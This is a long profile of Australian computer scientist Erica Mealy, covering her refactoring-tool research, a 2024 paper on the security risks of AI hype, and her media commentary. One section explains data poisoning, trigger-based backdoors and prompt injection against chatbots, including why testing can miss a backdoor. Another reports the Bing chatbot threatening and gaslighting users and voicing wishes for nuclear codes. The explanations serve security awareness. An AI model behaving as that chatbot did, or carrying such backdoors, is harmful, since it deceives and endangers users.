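# Erica Mealy: Australian computer science lecturer and technology commentator

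## Who is Erica Mealy, and how did she become a computer science lecturer?

Erica Mealy is an Australian computer scientist at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC, called USC in older sources), a public university in Queensland. She is a Senior Lecturer in Computer Science and Interim Discipline Lead for Technology in the School of Science, Technology and Engineering, and works at the Moreton Bay campus, near Brisbane. She researches how to design software around the people who use it. She also comments on AI and privacy on Australian radio and in The Conversation, a non-profit site where academics write for the public.

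Most public information about her career comes from her employer, UniSC. Her staff page, *Dr Erica Mealy*, lists her degrees, awards and teaching subjects. *Coding, teaching, talking tech*, an interview of 3 June 2025, gives some of the background. Universities write pages like these partly to attract students, and some of the wording is promotional, but the degrees and job titles are safe to rely on. Dates are harder to find, as the staff page gives a year for every award but none for any degree or job.

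### From a school computer lab to a doctorate

Mealy's father taught technology, and according to UniSC her favourite school holiday experience was watching him work in the computer labs at his school. She credits him and other good teachers for her career. She says she never really decided to become a lecturer, but kept asking questions and found she had a knack for explaining things. She used to joke that she was doing a PhD for lack of anything better to do.

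Mealy earned a Bachelor of Information Technology with honours and then a PhD in computer science, both at the University of Queensland in Brisbane. In Australia, honours usually means an extra research component and is a common way into a doctorate. UniSC gives no year for her first degree. The World Science Festival's *Erica Mealy*, a speaker biography from 2025, credits her with 25 years of coding, which would mean she started around 2000. But that figure may be rounded, and it doesn't show when she began her degree, since people learn to program at all ages.

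Mealy was doing research at the University of Queensland by 2006, when she and Paul Strooper, also at the university, assessed six tools for Java programmers in *Evaluating software refactoring tool support*. She received her doctorate in 2013 with a thesis, *End-to-end semi-automated software refactoring*, on tools that help programmers tidy up existing code without changing what it does. The seven years between the two would have left room for other work, but it is unclear whether she studied part-time.

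The thesis is an exercise in user-centred design, which means designing technology around the needs, abilities and tasks of the people who will use it. This approach has remained central to Mealy's work. A team finds out who the users are and what they are trying to do, builds a rough version, watches real users try it, fixes whatever caused them trouble, and repeats the process. In her abstract, Mealy explains why designers of programmers' tools can't rely on what they themselves would want. They have a detailed knowledge of programming languages and compilers (the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run) that a typical user lacks.

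### Trains, cricket and other industry work

Mealy has also built software outside universities. Her UniSC staff page lists work on sports analysis, train control, safety-critical software, embedded electronics, databases and the web. According to the 2025 interview, she worked on code to keep iron-ore trains running safely in the Pilbara, a mining region in northern Western Australia, and analysed data to improve the Australian cricket team's bowling and catching.

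Software is safety-critical when a fault in it could kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Such software is often embedded, meaning it runs on a computer inside another device, such as a railway signal or a brake controller. Developers of safety-critical systems have to work out beforehand how each part might fail and design it to fail harmlessly, so that a signal with a broken connection shows red rather than green.

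iTnews' *Ansaldo wins Rio Tinto automated rail deal* describes a use of such software in the Pilbara, though the contract has no known connection with Mealy. The signalling firm Ansaldo STS was to build a central "Vital Safety Server" to manage train movements for the mining company Rio Tinto, plus on-board units that could run the trains without drivers. The network covers about 1,500 kilometres from pit to port. If the software wrongly reports a stretch of track as empty, two loaded trains can collide.

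The cricket work carried no such danger. UniSC does not explain what data she had or whether anyone's bowling improved. It also does not name an employer or a date for either job, or say how large her part was. These omissions matter a little because "strong industrial experience" is one of the staff page's main claims for her. The range of fields is impressive and quite specific, but an outsider cannot tell whether she spent a few months or several years on a project.

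In 2015 Mealy was a finalist for an award open to women with less than seven years of industry experience. The other finalists in her category were medical and health researchers, so the organisers evidently counted research careers as industry. We therefore can't use that limit to work out how long she had spent in commercial software.

### Queensland University of Technology

By 2014 Mealy was at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), also in Brisbane, and she received its Vice-Chancellor's Performance award that year. UniSC does not say what post she held there or when she started.

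In 2015, while Mealy was at QUT, a media release of 24 August from Women in Technology (2015), the Queensland industry body for women in technology and the life sciences, described her as a researcher in user-centred design and wearable technology (electronics worn on the body or in clothes). She had designed teaching and outreach activities and raised over $30,000 in grants to pay for them. The release doesn't break down the sum, but her staff page lists two grants from that year that may well account for part of it. One was from Google's CS4HS scheme, which supported computer science teaching in high schools, and the other was from the small grants program of Digital Careers Australia.

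Women in Technology picked Mealy as one of four finalists for its Rising Star award, and she was the only one who worked in computing. Women in Technology's *2015 Award Winners* records that the judges gave the prize jointly to the vaccine researcher Melina Georgousakis and the nanomedicine researcher Michelle Tianqing Liu. In her comment for the release, Mealy argued that researchers get and keep funding through networks and relationships, which also expose them to points of view they would otherwise miss.

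Her art also draws on wearables. UniSC describes her as a visual artist who has exhibited collaborative works on the intersection of art, science, technology and design in Australia and overseas, but it doesn't name the works or venues.

### Joining UniSC

Mealy moved to UniSC between August 2015, when Women in Technology still placed her at QUT, and September 2019, when she was coordinating a new UniSC degree, according to *Newest computer degree for Moreton Bay campus*. She probably arrived before that month, since people rarely take charge of a finished degree as soon as they join. In the 2025 interview she also says "we" when discussing a 2018 curriculum decision, which may mean she was at UniSC by then, though people also say "we" about things their employer did before they joined.

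Mealy's UniSC staff page listed her as a Lecturer in May 2024, and still did in a copy from January 2025. The June 2025 interview gives her title as Senior Lecturer, the third of the five usual academic grades in Australia, above Lecturer and below Associate Professor. So she was most likely promoted in the first half of 2025, or slightly before if the staff page was out of date. In February 2026 UniSC's *Erica Mealy*, a separate research profile, listed her only as Senior Lecturer. By June UniSC had added the interim discipline role to her staff page. She may have taken it up between those months, or she may have held it already, since a research profile could leave out an administrative post.

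### Building a computer science degree

In 2019 Mealy coordinated UniSC's Bachelor of Computer Science, which the university planned to offer from 2020 at its new Moreton Bay campus. She said her team had designed it "from the ground up" after consulting the regional council and companies in Australia and abroad. Part of the case for the degree was an international submarine cable about to come ashore at Maroochydore, on the Sunshine Coast, which she expected to bring work for computer scientists to the region for 250 kilometres around. She also wanted the degree to raise skills and ambitions in fast-growing Moreton Bay.

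UniSC's *Bachelor of Computer Science*, a handbook entry from July 2019, sets out a three-year program of 24 courses. Every student was to learn programming, software development, AI and data analysis. Four of the 24 courses made up a specialisation, with a choice of three:

- cloud and mobile computing
- cyber security
- wearables and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection)

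UniSC called its wearables option the only one of its kind in Australia. It does not say whose idea the option was, though Mealy may have influenced the choice, given her work at QUT.

In the 2025 interview, Mealy says UniSC was among the first to make an AI course compulsory, "back in 2018", four years before ChatGPT made AI widely known. The new degree did not start until 2020, so the course may have begun in an older program, perhaps the information and communications degree that UniSC already taught at Sippy Downs, or she may be dating the decision rather than the first class. She does not compare UniSC with other universities to support her claim that it was among the first. The handbook confirms that AI was part of the new degree's core before the degree opened. Students can now also take a course on building AI systems, called practical machine learning.

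Mealy also worked on UniSC's later addition of industry credentials, which lets students earn certificates from Microsoft and Cisco during the degree. People from companies such as Amazon help teach the machine-learning and cloud courses. She says employers often hire students before they graduate, and that the certificates help because they show students have met an international standard as well as UniSC's own. She gives no employment figures, and concedes that she sounds a bit like a marketing spiel. The credentials won UniSC an international award from Prodigy Learning, a company that supplies one of the platforms the university uses.

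### In the classroom

Mealy teaches programming, data structures and algorithms, digital ethics, the Internet of Things and user-centred design. Data structures organise information so that a program can find and change it quickly, and algorithms are the step-by-step procedures for doing so. Her World Science Festival biography lists ethics and programming as the two things she most loves to teach. She also gives regular public talks for the university on automation, how AI differs from it, women in technology and the future of business, according to *Author archives* at LLRX, an online journal on law and technology.

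The 2025 interview credits her with "several teaching awards", but her staff page lists a commendation, which ranks below an award, in UniSC's 2019 Vice-Chancellor and President's Award for Excellence in Learning and Teaching. The 2014 QUT prize was for performance, which may or may not have meant teaching. Asked for her proudest achievement, Mealy names the moment when students see their own potential and go out into industry.

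Those students vary widely. She mentions some with cochlear implants, working with an Auslan (Australian sign language) interpreter, and one who was legally blind. Some had been coding since they were toddlers, and others had never touched a computer before they enrolled. She wants this variety because she argues that everyone needs to take part in building technology if it is going to serve everyone.

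Her first example is an automatic hand dryer that works only for white people. Many such devices send out light and switch on when enough of it bounces back. Darker skin can reflect less light, so a sensor that engineers have adjusted using pale hands may fail to detect a dark one. Mealy says the teams missed the fault because their engineers, designers and testers all had white skin. Her other example is a voice app from the United States that can't understand an Australian accent. She gives both examples in an interview, without naming the products or showing how often such failures happen.

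Someone has to think of testing a dryer on a wider range of hands, and a colleague whom a dryer has left with wet hands is more likely to suggest it. Mealy's thesis made much the same point about programmers' tools, where designers who took themselves as typical users overlooked other people's problems. An all-white team could still have caught the dryer fault with this kind of testing, which user-centred design already calls for, and a diverse team that skipped it could still ship a bad dryer. With accents, a diverse team won't be enough, since speech software learns from recordings and someone still has to collect Australian voices.

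## What did her doctoral research on programmers' tools show?

Mealy's doctoral research was on tools for refactoring, which means tidying up code without changing what it does. She found that the tools of the time helped with only part of the job, and built one that covered all of it but left the decisions to the programmer. In a trial with nine professional developers, a small sample, her tool supported them better than existing ones did.

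### Refactoring and bad smells

Suppose an online shop has to add 10% tax to its prices. The code for the shopping cart multiplies each price by 1.1, and so does the code for invoices and the code for refunds. This works, but if the tax rate changes, a programmer has to find and correct all three places, and missing one could give customers the wrong refund. To avoid this, the programmer can write a single function that adds the tax and have the cart, invoices and refunds all use it. Customers see the same prices as before, and the rate is now in one place.

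Programmers call the repeated calculation a "bad smell" or "code smell", meaning a sign that the code may have a design problem. *Interactive Ambient Visualizations for Soft Advice* (Murphy-Hill, Barik and Black, 2013) lists several others, including functions too long to understand easily and "magic numbers", such as a 1.1 with no name to explain it. Deciding whether to act on a smell takes some judgement.

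Even a small refactoring can go wrong. If the invoice code rounds the tax on each item and the cart code rounds only the total, merging the two will change what some customers pay by a cent or so. Find-and-replace isn't safe either. In *Improving the Usability of Refactoring Tools for Software Change Tasks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Bergen in Norway, Eilertsen (2021) gives the example of renaming a variable from "i" to "foo", which would also turn every "int" (Java's word for a whole number) into "foont". Refactoring tools avoid this by working from the program's structure instead of its text. They also check for problems, such as a new name that other code already uses.

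### What the tools left out

The case for such tools is largely financial. Mealy and Strooper write that up to 75% of a system's cost comes after release, in maintenance and further development. Cleaner code should reduce that cost, provided that cleaning it isn't too expensive.

In 2004 the researchers Mens and Tourwé had described refactoring as a process of six steps, which Eilertsen sets out:

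1. Find the code that needs work.
2. Choose a refactoring.
3. Make sure it will preserve the program's behaviour.
4. Apply it.
5. Assess whether the code, or the work on it, has improved.
6. Update the tests, documentation and anything else that has to match.

In their 2006 evaluation, Mealy and Strooper compared six Java tools against this process. They used DESMET, a method for evaluating software engineering tools, and combined a list of the functions a tool would need with a case study. According to Mahmood and Reddy, in *Usability of Refactoring Tools for Java Development*, Mealy and Strooper concluded that each tool helped with only one stage and gave users too little control. They also thought the tools for inspecting code were not yet ready for industry.

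In the shop example, one tool might find the three copies of the tax calculation and another might move a calculation into a function. The programmer would have to take the results from the first tool to the second and work out the steps in between.

Eilertsen calls the 2006 paper the first investigation of how usable refactoring tools are. The paper mainly compared features, so it could show that a function was missing but not how much programmers minded. In her thesis, *End-to-end semi-automated software refactoring*, Mealy later linked the tools' problems to designers who had consulted few or no users.

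### Eighty-one requirements

A year later, in *Improving usability of software refactoring tools*, Mealy, Carrington and colleagues (2007) worked out what a refactoring tool would have to do to be usable. They started from ISO 9241-11, an international standard that defines usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular people can reach their goals in a particular setting. They also merged 11 published collections of usability guidelines into one list, from which they derived 81 requirements.

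Eilertsen quotes two of the requirements. A tool must find code smells automatically, and it must let users view, change or cancel its suggestions before it applies them. Mealy and colleagues used the full set of requirements to study Condenser, RefactorIT and the programming environment Eclipse, which they tried with and without a plug-in called Simian UI. They then chose some of the requirements to build into a prototype.

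The number of merged guidelines is uncertain. Mealy and colleagues' abstract for an April 2007 conference gives 38, but *Engineering Usability for Software Refactoring Tools* (Mealy, 2007), from that summer, gives 34. Mahmood and Reddy also use 34 and cite the April paper, so 34 may be the better figure. Both abstracts give the number of requirements as 81.

Mahmood and Reddy reused the guidelines in 2010 to see whether the tools had improved. They tested IntelliJ IDEA, JBuilder and a newer version of RefactorIT on a student's bowling game of about 2,000 lines and on part of Google Web Toolkit, about 110,000 lines long. They rated each tool from 1 to 5 on every guideline. The tools received 55% to 69% of the available points, compared with 55% to 67% in the earlier study, and Mahmood and Reddy concluded that usability had not significantly improved.

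That comparison is shaky because Mahmood and Reddy didn't have the 81 requirements, so they scored tools somewhat differently from Mealy and colleagues, and because RefactorIT was the only tool in both studies. Mahmood and Reddy's specific findings are more useful. All three of their tools made it easy to undo a change, but they automated little of the tedious work and usually gave an obscure error message and no help when a refactoring failed.

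### Dividing the work between programmer and tool

Mealy and colleagues also used the Fitts list, the psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 guide to which tasks suit people and which suit machines. Fitts thought people were better at judgement and improvising, and machines at speed, repetition and routine calculation. Mealy came back to the list in her 2023 commentary on AI.

If the list were applied to the online shop, the tool would find every place that multiplies by 1.1 and update the code. The programmer would decide which of those calculations belong together. A 10% tax and a 10% delivery surcharge look identical in the code, but they should stay separate because they will change for different reasons.

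Dividing work this way has a weakness, because people learn from doing tasks that a machine could do better. For example, a programmer who reads every place that uses a calculation learns how the system fits together. In *Holistic Semi-Automated Software Refactoring*, Mealy (2007) therefore also considered situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in a system and what is likely to happen next. She proposed a division that would spare programmers unnecessary processing while maintaining their understanding of the code, and compared four tools against it to identify their shortcomings.

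This is semi-automation, in which the machine does part of a task while the person keeps making decisions and understands what is being done. Mahmood and Reddy describe three levels of automation for refactoring:

- **Assisted:** the tool finds smells and suggests what to do about them.
- **Severity-based:** the tool fixes simple problems itself, up to a limit that the user sets.
- **Global:** the tool fixes everything it finds.

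Mealy's approach is closest to the assisted level, since the programmer stays involved throughout.

### StenchBlossom++

For her thesis, Mealy built a tool along these lines, called StenchBlossom++. She followed the usability engineering life cycle of Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in interface design. It is a form of user-centred design in which the team also studies existing products and sets usability goals before building anything. She had already done much of the early work in her 2006 and 2007 studies.

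The name refers to Stench Blossom, an existing Eclipse plug-in by Emerson Murphy-Hill and Andrew Black. In languages such as Java, "++" means "add one". Mealy may well have met them or at least known their work by 2007, as dblp's *WRT@ECOOP 2007*, an index of papers from a Berlin workshop on refactoring tools, lists two short papers by her and one by them, "Why Don't People Use Refactoring Tools?".

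Stench Blossom draws a half-circle of coloured petals behind the code, at the right-hand edge of the window. Each petal stands for one smell, and a longer petal means a stronger smell. Pointing at a petal shows the smell's name, and clicking the name shows an explanation and highlights the code responsible.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues deliberately left suggestions for fixing the code out of the plug-in, partly because experienced users like to feel in charge. They also point out that a programmer can split up a long function in so many ways that listing them all would be overwhelming.

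Mealy designed StenchBlossom++ to support the whole process. In the shop example, it would presumably have led the programmer from the repeated calculation to the new function, whereas Stench Blossom would have explained the smell and left her to fix it. This addresses the main complaint from 2006. But it also makes it easier for a busy programmer to accept a change without thinking, so it matters a lot how the tool keeps her involved.

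Mealy reports in her abstract that StenchBlossom++ was more usable, and that in a pilot study with nine industrial software developers it supported refactoring better than existing tools. The abstract includes no scores.

Nine people are enough to find most of a tool's serious flaws. If a button confuses one user in three, the chance that it confuses none of the nine is under 3%. A group that small is much less useful for showing that one tool is better than another. If two tools were equally good and each developer were equally likely to prefer either one, seven or more of the nine would still favour the new tool about 9% of the time.

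Small studies can detect large effects, though. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested Stench Blossom on 12 programmers, who found a median of 21 smells with the tool and 11 without it. Only one did worse with it. The programmers were allowed to read the smells off the screen, which makes the result less impressive, but chance is unlikely to explain it. If StenchBlossom++ helped as much, nine developers could have been enough to show it.

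The benefit Mealy cared about most was that programmers would go on understanding their code. That would probably have been harder to test in a pilot, because testing it would mean returning weeks or months later and asking the programmers to fix something.

### Can a tool do too much?

Mealy argues in the thesis that fully automating a process can weaken people's understanding of the system, even though people seem to want full automation. This is plausible because programmers use a rough mental map of the code to guess where a fault might be. If a tool rearranges the code while they are doing something else, their map is out of date, and they may not find out until something breaks.

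Eilertsen's thesis has some evidence for this. She watched 17 people with programming experience work on three tasks each, which gave them 51 opportunities to use a refactoring tool. They used one in 17 of those. One developer didn't want to rely on a tool that wouldn't help them learn the code, and expected that working by hand would make later changes faster. Another used a tool to delete part of a function's input, then realised it would be hard to tell what some of the tests had been checking.

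But two others used a tool's previews and warnings to learn which code a change would affect, and edited some of it by hand before letting the tool finish. So a tool can also add to a programmer's understanding if it shows enough of what it is about to do. These findings come from watching and interviewing a small group, and they don't show how much anyone remembered afterwards.

Programmers also probably want full automation less than Mealy supposed. Eilertsen cites studies in which they did between 50% and 90% of their refactoring by hand. Some didn't know a suitable tool existed, and others didn't trust it or found it a nuisance, so protecting their understanding was at most one of several reasons.

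But doing everything by hand can take much longer. In one study that Eilertsen describes, researchers estimated that tools could have cut two weeks of restructuring to a day. Mealy's compromise makes sense if programmers can save most of that time and still know what has changed. That may be harder now that they can ask a language model to find the smells and rewrite the code in one go, which is much closer to full automation than anything she or Eilertsen studied.

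### How programmers really refactor

Eilertsen credits the 2006 and 2007 papers as important early work, and she too built on ISO 9241-11. Her main criticism is that Mealy and her co-authors assumed programmers refactor to remove smells. Later studies found that programmers mostly refactor in small steps while adding a feature or fixing a bug, often before a smell develops. That makes automatic smell detection less important than it looked in 2007.

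This is a fair criticism of the 81 requirements, but it may apply less to StenchBlossom++. Murphy-Hill and colleagues designed the original Stench Blossom for programmers who refactor in the middle of other work, so it shows smells only in the code they are editing. If Mealy kept that feature, her tool would have suited the way most people refactor.

The requirement that users can preview and cancel changes has held up better, in that popular tools now allow this. However, Eilertsen notes that many programmers don't look at the previews, and that no study has shown that they work. In Eilertsen's most complicated task, seven of the nine developers who tried a refactoring tool had to compare the old and new code afterwards to understand what the tool had done, although they had looked at the previews or warnings first.

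Eilertsen proposes a tool that applies a refactoring one step at a time, so the programmer can stop, inspect the code and make other edits before continuing. In the shop example, the programmer could switch the cart to the new tax function and run the tests before moving on to the invoices.

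## What has she researched at the University of the Sunshine Coast?

Mealy's best-documented research at UniSC is a 2024 paper, written with three colleagues, on the security risks companies take when they rush to adopt generative AI. The paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment. She has also worked on privacy for people with disability and on a data system for a wildlife hospital, but UniSC has released few details of either.

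### The AI hype paper

In *AI hype as a cyber security risk*, Declan Humphreys, Abigail Koay, Dennis Desmond and Mealy (2024) argue that companies have a moral duty to consider the security risks of AI hype when they adopt the technology. Humphreys, a UniSC lecturer in cyber security, is the corresponding author of the article, which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *AI and Ethics*. The paper has no statement of who contributed what, but Mealy may have contributed to the part about people relying too much on machines, which is closest to her doctoral work. She told UniSC in 2025 that the harms of AI hype were a core part of her research.

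The argument starts with companies' fear of falling behind. IBM had warned that firms slow to adopt generative AI would be "stuck in the control tower", and in another IBM study nearly 80% of UK businesses had adopted it or planned to within a year. Humphreys and colleagues contrast this enthusiasm with how little companies were doing about security. They rely on surveys by IBM and the consultancy McKinsey:

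- 96% of executives expected generative AI to make a security breach likely within three years (IBM).
- 69% of executives said innovation took precedence over security (IBM).
- Only 24% of generative AI projects would include a cyber security component within six months (IBM).
- 53% of organisations saw cyber security as a risk of generative AI, and 38% were working to reduce it (McKinsey).

These figures date from 2023, so they describe the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, not how companies behave now. The 96% reflects what executives expected, not a count of breaches. IBM also sells AI and security services, so it stood to gain if executives felt they had to adopt AI and then protect it. McKinsey's numbers are less alarming. If the 38% all came from the 53%, about seven in ten of the organisations that saw the risk were doing something about it.

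### Leaks, poisoned data and backdoors

Most of the real incidents in the paper were accidents. Samsung employees typed confidential source code into ChatGPT, a bug in ChatGPT exposed users' chat histories, and AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally leaked 38 terabytes of private data. Microsoft's staff caused that leak, not a model, so it is better evidence of careless storage than of a problem with generative AI.

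The paper also covers deliberate attacks. Researchers had shown that some were possible, but the authors knew of no malicious use at the time and called some of the threats speculative.

If a travel insurer trains a chatbot on its past claims, which contain medical histories and passport numbers, a stranger might be able to extract some of this information by asking the right questions. Researchers had done this to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses. They could recover a detail even if it appeared only once in the training data.

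Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data that a model learns from. Language models learn from huge numbers of web pages, and anyone can publish one. A fraudulent clinic could buy up lapsed travel sites and fill them with praise for itself. If the next model learns from those pages, the insurer's chatbot might send sick travellers there. Humphreys and colleagues cite research in which an attacker needed to control only 0.01% of a dataset, which could cost as little as US$60, though they add that this may not hold for every dataset. In a dataset of a billion pages, 0.01% is still 100,000 pages.

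A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The insurer's model might handle claims correctly for months, then approve any claim that contains a particular odd phrase. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, since nobody would think to type the phrase. The paper's example, from Google researchers, is an image-classification tool that an attacker uploads to the code-sharing site GitHub. The tool seems to work normally, but the right trigger makes it download malware.

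The paper's description of indirect prompt injection as planting instructions in training data is more questionable. The term usually means hiding instructions in something the model reads while it is working, such as an email or a web page. The difference matters because the insurer could check all its training data and still have a chatbot that follows an instruction hidden in a customer's claim form.

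### What companies owe people

Humphreys and colleagues argue that companies owe a duty of care to the customers and staff whose data they hold, because a breach can lead to identity fraud, distress and financial loss. Companies also have a financial reason to protect that data, as IBM put the average cost of a breach in 2023 at US$4.45 million.

To work out what the duty requires, the authors use five principles:

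- beneficence, or doing good
- non-maleficence, or avoiding harm
- autonomy, or letting people decide for themselves
- justice, which covers fair treatment and a way to seek redress
- explicability, or being able to explain how a system works and who is responsible for it

All the principles except explicability are standard in medical ethics. The authors prefer these principles to general moral theories such as utilitarianism, which they find hard to apply to practical problems like tracing a hacker through innocent people's computers.

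Autonomy probably gives the most definite result. If a customer asks the insurer to delete her file, the insurer can remove it from the database, but the chatbot has already learned from it. According to the authors, the only way to undo that is to delete the model and train a new one. So the insurer would need to ask her before training, because saying no afterwards would achieve little. The authors don't go as far as saying the law should require this. They also ask whether a company needs separate consent to type a customer's details into a finished model.

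auDA (2025), the non-profit that runs Australia's .au internet addresses, reported that 70% of Australians want control over the use of their data to train AI. This figure doesn't measure how many would refuse if a company asked.

The principles are less helpful when they conflict. Training on every past claim might make the chatbot better at helping customers, but asking permission first would leave it with fewer claims to learn from. The paper acknowledges that what is best for a company's profits may not be best for its workers or customers, but it doesn't rank the principles or explain how to trade one off against another.

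### Over-trust and over-reliance

The authors think two habits, over-trust and over-reliance, make these dangers worse. Over-trust generally means believing a system to be more reliable than it is, but the authors use the word mainly for security, as when staff assume a chatbot is a safe place for confidential information. Over-reliance means depending on a system for work or decisions it should not handle alone. At the insurer, a clerk who over-trusts a public chatbot might paste in a customer's medical report, and one who over-relies on it might reject the claim because the chatbot recommended rejecting it.

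The evidence that people over-rely on AI is stronger than the evidence for most of the attacks, because it comes from studies of how people behave. Humphreys and colleagues cite research in which people followed an AI's advice even when they would have chosen better alone. This is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Pilots are also prone to it and need special training to overcome it. But much of this research is older than ChatGPT, so it can't show how far office workers over-rely on chatbots.

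One possible remedy is to have the AI give reasons for its answers, so people can spot mistakes. The authors say it is debatable whether this works. The previews in Eilertsen's study of refactoring tools had a similar weakness.

Over-reliance can also help an attacker. In one demonstration, researchers planted instructions that made a language model ask users questions until it had learned their real names. An employee who is used to chatting with the company's assistant might answer without thinking. Programmers face a more direct risk, because earlier versions of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, sometimes recommended insecure code. A programmer who accepts such code without reading it puts the weakness into the company's software.

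### The checklist

The paper ends with five recommendations for companies:

1. Design AI models securely and ethically.
2. Collect data fairly and legally.
3. Store data securely.
4. Check models after retraining and keep monitoring them.
5. Train and support staff.

To follow the fourth, the insurer could ask its chatbot the same 500 questions before and after each retraining. If the chatbot's answer on cancelled flights has changed but the rules haven't, the new data may be the cause, and the insurer can hold back the update. The fourth specifies only "sufficient checks and tests", so a company would have to design something like this itself. The test would miss a backdoor unless one of the 500 questions happened to contain the trigger.

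The recommendations on design, data collection and retraining are mainly for companies that build or train their own models. A small firm that pays for a ready-made chatbot controls none of these things. Yet the authors cite a finding that 55% of AI failures stem from outside suppliers' tools, so the checklist offers the least help with a common source of failure. They recognise that good protection can be expensive. Morgan Stanley reportedly used 1,000 financial managers to fine-tune its model, and a Salesforce package for protecting company data reportedly cost $360,000 a year.

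Staff training is probably the most useful item for most companies, because even a firm with no influence over the model can tell employees what not to type into it and which answers to check.

### Press coverage

UniSC publicised the paper in February 2024 in an article titled *Corporate race to use AI puts public at risk*. The article opens by describing a rush by Australian companies to use generative AI, but the paper includes no survey of Australian companies, and the figures it gives a location for are British or global. UniSC also wrote that the paper "found" many companies making or buying AI without considering hacking, which makes an argument sound like the paper's own measurement.

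The trade publication iTnews covered the study in *University study warns of AI risks*, which repeated the main warnings and the checklist and added the authors' complaint about a lack of critical thinking in the corporate sector. Both articles quoted only Humphreys by name. UniSC listed Mealy as a co-author, but iTnews didn't mention her.

### Project Cassowary

Mealy's Project Cassowary is about people who may have little choice but to trust an app with their data. For example, a blind man might use an app that scans his post with his phone's camera and reads it aloud. The app handles his bank statements and prescriptions, but without it he may have to ask a neighbour to read them.

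The project received $40,000 in February 2025, one of 15 equal grants listed in auDA's *Meet the projects*. UniSC and its partner, the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, planned to create a framework for assessing how well accessibility apps protect their users' privacy and security. Mealy said that needing extra support doesn't make someone less worthy of having their data protected.

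auDA's *Promoting digital inclusion* describes the method as user-centred design and co-design, which means that people with disability help to create the framework as well as try it out. The plan also involved app developers and experts in security and disability support. This should help the team to ask the right questions. A security specialist might want the blind man's app to demand a long password every time, which could make it too tiresome to use.

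There is some evidence that the framework is needed. *Decoding the Privacy Policies of Assistive Technologies* (2024) examined the policies of 18 products and found no protections for people with disabilities. It also found that companies had structured the policies to protect themselves legally, and not always to protect users' privacy. But a policy is only a company's account of what it does with data, so a framework that also tests the apps could detect an app that sends data somewhere its policy rules out.

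A poor rating would be of limited use to someone with only one app that works for him, unless it leads the developer to improve the app.

In June 2025 Mealy said she was excited about the project "going live", but no results seem to be public yet. UniSC's *Project Cassowary*, an undated web page, lists her as the contact and jokingly describes the project as still a secret. Neither EFA's *Chair's Report 2025* (2025) nor auDA's report for that year mentions it. Both are brief summaries, so they may have left the project out because it was unfinished.

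### The wildlife hospital and other interests

Mealy has also worked on interfaces and systems for the Australia Zoo Wildlife Hospital. UniSC says the aim is to store data so that staff can spend less time on administration and more on saving animals. It doesn't describe the system, say whether the hospital uses it or give any figures for time saved.

Mealy describes part of her research more generally as designing software that lets researchers concentrate on science instead of endlessly entering and processing data. UniSC has a studio that builds software for researchers in other fields, according to UniSC's *About the Smart Computing research cluster*, but UniSC doesn't say whether Mealy works there. The cluster includes Project Cassowary. UniSC also lists papers on subjects such as smart homes and telepresence robots without naming their authors, so the list doesn't show whether Mealy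 wrote any of them.

Her UniSC staff page also lists smart cities and wearable technology as interests. Smart cities use sensors and data to run services such as traffic lights and street lighting. She offers research students projects on managing this data, on wearables, and on combining readings from several sensors. She doesn't seem to have published a paper on smart cities or wearables while at UniSC, though a full list of her publications might include one. In May 2020 she gave a half-hour public webinar on wearables, which UniSC's *'Smart clothes' on agenda for Moreton Minds talk* advertised as a chance to ask about devices near, on or in our bodies.

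## How did she come to comment publicly on AI, and what has she argued?

Mealy's earliest datable public comment on AI is from February 2023, when she suggested shutting down Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. She has since written about online tracking, digital ID and AI for The Conversation, and become a regular guest on ABC radio. Her main complaint is that people adopt AI before working out what it is good for.

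### How it started

No public source explains how she got into media work. She may have started because she likes explaining things, which is also why she teaches, and her public talks on AI and automation had given her practice. The LLRX biography that mentions these talks uses the university's old abbreviation, USC, so she may well have been giving them before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

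UniSC's press office probably played a part too. The news list on her UniSC staff page begins with the Bing statement, dated 21 February 2023, when ChatGPT was less than three months old and reporters needed people who could explain chatbots. The page also lists her specialist areas for the media, including automation and user design but not AI.

### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine earlier that month. In long conversations it sometimes produced insults and threats, or insisted that users were wrong about plain facts. In a UniSC press release, *Why the behavior of the Bing search chatbot is a serious threat*, Mealy said it was time to consider shutting the experiment down. She listed its gaslighting, its threats, and its stated desires to be alive, obtain nuclear codes and create a killer virus.

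Those desires match the ones in a conversation that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had published the week before. He had asked the chatbot about a hidden "shadow self", and it gave the kind of answer you would expect from a science-fiction story. The exchange is poor evidence that the software wanted anything, and better evidence that Microsoft had released a product without knowing how it would behave in a long conversation. A threatening reply can distress a vulnerable user even if there is no intention behind it.

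Mealy also said Microsoft did not appear to have programmed Bing to follow Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, fictional rules from 1942 that forbid robots to harm people. Many of Asimov's own stories are about the laws going wrong. Developers can train a language model to refuse some requests and can filter its output, but they can't write "do not harm humans" into the code and rely on it.

Her more practical proposal was to decide which tasks are appropriate for AI, much as the Fitts list set out which tasks suited earlier machines. She also warned that people over-trust technology and lose the skills they hand over to it. Microsoft kept the chatbot running but limited the length of conversations, and later renamed it Copilot.

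According to the press release, she was a leading authority on AI who had spent more than 20 years researching and teaching AI and ethics. Her known publications don't show 20 years of AI research. Her 2006 and 2007 publications and her 2013 thesis are about refactoring tools, and the AI hype paper came out a year after the Bing statement. But her refactoring work was about how people and automated tools should share a job, which is close to what she was commenting on. According to her staff page, she has been writing code for over 20 years, so the press office may have confused her coding experience with her AI experience.

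Mealy was more hopeful about AI that August, in UniSC's *Humanoid's Robotic Helpers*. She looked forward to robots that would take over dangerous work such as mining and help older people live at home for longer. She was concerned with what AI should do rather than what it can do.

### Chrome's ad tracking

Mealy's first known article for The Conversation, which publishes articles written by academics and edited by journalists, appeared on 11 September 2023. UniSC's research repository dates it to 2019, which must be a mistake because the article cites browser figures from May 2023. Other outlets can republish the site's articles for free, so copies of hers appear elsewhere.

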